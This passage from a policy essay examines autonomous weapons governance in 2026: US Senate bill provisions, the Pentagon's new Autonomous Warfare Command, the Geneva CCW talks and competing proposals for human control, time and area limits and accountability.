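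Some senators worried about a hasty rewrite of the directive. In a letter that month, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned of risks to US troops and allies, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if the new directive sped up fielding, shortened testing or weakened human judgment. The Patriot deaths support his concern that autonomous weapons also endanger the side that uses them.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, but would also write the senior review into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the weapons would have to let people supervise them and intervene or stop them, have a fail-safe for manual control, and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also keep a record of failures and near misses. This could be one of the bill's most useful provisions,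 since the Army had only anecdotal reports of Patriot's near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, twelve years before the fatal accidents.

A radar hunter without a data link would have difficulty meeting the requirements for supervision and manual control, though much would depend on how the Pentagon interpreted them. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), from which the committee borrowed heavily, refers to people supervising, intervening in or terminating the use of force "when appropriate given system design". The Pentagon could argue that continuous supervision is not appropriate for a weapon designed to work without a link.

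The committee also gave more work to the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds. Testing a swarm against a clever opponent takes test ranges, aircraft and people, and an office without them might have to rely on the manufacturer's results.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the new command on 30 September. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, calls it the military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services. Each service will set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

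An internal memo of 30 November set a tight schedule for the project, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The services were to receive instructions on careers in robotics by 4 December, and officials are to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of the year. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but the memo says that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

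The memo describes the command's mission as building cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and "winning the cost exchange". The price of stopping Gerans shows that these are real problems. The command is also supposed to have powers like those of a military service, which could include buying weapons. Under the 2023 directive, services design weapons and submit them for review, while combatant commanders may use them only in the ways reviewers approved. An organisation that did both would have a strong interest in quick approval. It would also be well placed to collect accident reports and train operators consistently, if its leaders gave those jobs as much attention as production.

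### Geneva, November 2026

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. Their review conference was scheduled for 16 to 20 November and ended in the early hours of the 21st.

Most governments at the Geneva talks wanted binding rules. The legal news site Jurist reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a new protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. A proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week, and a dozen states backed a one-year deadline.

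The United States preferred voluntary standards. Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons, and it blocked the conference's agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed:

1. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol.
2. By Thursday evening, alternatives had appeared in brackets. States might "consider and formulate" instead of negotiating, and an "instrument" might replace the protocol.
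3. On Friday the draft became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3.30 a.m. both had gone.

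The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of government experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

Løvold favours a treaty and blames both the United States and Russia, but his account of the last night points mainly to Russia, whose head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised any negotiations. The United States did less to block the final wording but benefited from it, since it can also veto any later move towards binding rules. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating a binding agreement. The Swiss view is defensible only because the experts now have a text to produce and a deadline,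 and the states that refused to negotiate in November can refuse again in 2028.

### Control, judgment and limits

Governments also disagree about what role people should keep in attacks. Deveraux says that "meaningful human control" usually means people are involved throughout an attack, while "appropriate human judgment" is more permissive and concerns only the attack's critical parts. Russia rejected "meaningful human control" in 2024, saying that the phrase had no general relation to law and politicised the talks. The distinction is not always clear in national policies. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight" in one document and "meaningful human control" in another, and that NATO's wording is "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

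Limits on use may be more practical than any of these phrases. In 2023 the Geneva experts agreed that states developing such weapons should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation. They also called for adequate training. The agreement of November 2026 neither makes these recommendations binding nor requires the new instrument to include them.

Such limits can greatly reduce the danger to bystanders. Suppose an average of 0.02 objects that the software might mistake for a target appear per square kilometre per hour. A drone that searches 25 square kilometres for nine hours would encounter, on average, 4.5 of them (0.02 × 25 × 9). If it searched five square kilometres for one hour, it would encounter an average of 0.1, or 45 times fewer. Halving the software's error rate would only halve the danger. Limiting the types of target would reduce the danger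 further, because far fewer objects resemble an air-defence radar than resemble a truck.

The limits also reduce the chance of finding the real target. If a hidden radar switches on once at a random moment during nine hours, a weapon that waits for one hour has an 11% chance of being there when it does. An army would resist a strict limit on Harpy mainly for this reason, since the weapon's value comes largely from waiting.

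An onboard timer and map still work when the radio does not. They would end the weapon's search, even though news of a ceasefire could not reach it.

### How much jamming rewards giving up control

A common objection to any rule on human control is that a side that ignores it gains an advantage when communications are jammed. If one army's drones stop when they lose contact and the other's keep searching for targets, the first army may lose. The size of the advantage depends on what the rule forbids.

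Suppose an army sends 100 drones and jamming cuts the links to 60, after operators have already marked targets for 40 of those 60. If drones must stop when they lose contact, only the 40 still connected can attack. If disconnected drones may finish attacks on targets a person has already selected, 80 can. If they may also look for new targets, all 100 can. Dropping human selection therefore adds only 20 of the 60 disconnected drones. If the software finds the right kind of target 60% of the time, 12 of those 20 attack the right kind of target and eight attack something else.

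Letting drones search for their own targets helps an army much more at long range. If the jamming begins before anyone has marked a target, all 60 drones benefit from being allowed to search, but none benefit from being allowed only to finish attacks that a person has selected. Armies will therefore be most tempted to allow searching for weapons that hunt moving targets far behind the front, and much less tempted for a first-person-view drone that loses its link just before impact. An army attacking a bridge or a power station gains little from it at either range, because a person can choose a fixed target days in advance.

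Ukraine and Russia have also found ways to keep people in control when signals are jammed, such as fibre-optic cables and relay drones. These cost money, limit range or give the enemy something else to attack, so they only partly overcome the objection.

### A ban on independent use

Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues, a group of AI researchers, proposed a ban in 2024 on using autonomous weapons independently of humans. They were concerned more with the causes of war than with civilian deaths. Like Kallenborn, they feared that governments might start wars more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers and so faced less opposition at home.

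A ban on attacks without human target selection would prohibit Harpy-type searches. It would also prohibit the drones found in Zaporizhzhia, if they chose their own targets. A drone could still finish an attack on a truck that a pilot had marked, so the jamming objection to the ban is fairly weak at short range. At long range, an army would have to give up a real advantage and trust that its enemy had done the same. That trust would be hard to establish because outsiders often cannot tell afterwards whether a person chose the target, as the Kargu-2 report showed.

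The ban would also do less to prevent wars than its supporters might hope. Russia's ordinary Gerans fly to places that people selected, so the campaign against Ukrainian cities could continue almost unchanged. Remote operators can also fight from the rear, so an attack puts fewer of the attacker's soldiers at risk even though a person makes every decision. To keep war politically difficult, a rule would have to keep soldiers at risk, and few governments would agree to that.

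### Meaningful human command

Another approach is to exercise human control earlier. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher Kate Devitt compares a commander's instructions to an advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later cannot speak for themselves. A commander would likewise decide beforehand what a weapon may do when people cannot respond in time.

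This approach answers the objection about jamming, because the weapon already has its instructions when the link fails. It could also make better use of people's time. An officer planning an attack can spend an hour considering where civilians are and what the weapon might confuse with a target, while an operator approving 30 targets may have only a few seconds for each.

But a patient's directive concerns the patient, who has agreed to it, whereas the people in a weapon's search area have agreed to nothing, and the commander may know little about them. The instructions also depend on an accurate forecast. An order to attack tanks in an empty valley for 20 minutes may remain sound until the weapon has finished, but an order to attack vehicles around a town for nine hours probably will not, because people will move. For command to be meaningful, the commander must be able to predict roughly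 what the weapon will encounter, which again requires limits on time, area and targets.

The software must also be able to carry out the instructions. For example, a drone that cannot recognise surrender cannot follow an order to spare people who are surrendering.

### Deveraux's employment principles

Deveraux thinks the US directive has a lot of guidance on building autonomous weapons but too little on using them. His proposals cover certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

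Under certification, operators would earn a formal qualification through classes and simulated missions, and one organisation would be responsible for doctrine and training. Hawley found that Patriot crews' training was weak because it focused on rote drills. Certification would address this weakness only if the simulations included situations in which the weapon makes an error.

Deveraux would let the level of command with authority over the weapons vary with the danger. A division or joint task force might control weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion could launch less controversial ones. He argues that proper planning by trained staff satisfies the requirement for human judgment, as it does for other destructive weapons. He warns that reserving launch decisions for the highest levels would limit how often armies could use the weapons, turning a tactical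 tool into a strategic one.

A checklist for each mission would set most of the restrictions, including flight paths, attack areas and how long a weapon may operate without human contact. Deveraux also suggests that the Pentagon could forbid attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that look like civilian ones. He prefers a few firm prohibitions to a short list of permitted targets because he fears such a list would make the weapons much less useful. For cities, a short list of permitted targets seems safer, because nobody can name in advance everything that software might mistake for a target.

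Deveraux's principles allow for jamming better than a ban does. He gives poor communications as one possible reason to use an autonomous weapon, and the time limit would still apply after the link failed. But commanders might treat jamming as standing permission, and in Ukraine, where jamming is common along the front, using autonomous weapons this way could quickly become normal.

A deeper problem is Deveraux's claim that a human is "always in the loop" because people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide where to use it. This is also true of the worst uses. The Russian crew in Zaporizhzhia chose the drone, the city and apparently the petrol station, but could do nothing when the drone missed. If every weapon is under human control by definition, the term no longer indicates whether people can stop it. Deveraux's detailed restrictions do more to protect people than his definition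 does.

His proposals may add most on accountability. He wants compulsory investigations and a shared database of accidents, like those in aviation safety. He also doubts that armies can always meet the directive's demand for software whose decisions people can explain, and expects more checking after the event instead. A drone that has no radio link and explodes leaves little to check, but the mission order, the target list and the limits on time and area can stay at the launch site, and an investigator could compare them with what the drone hit.
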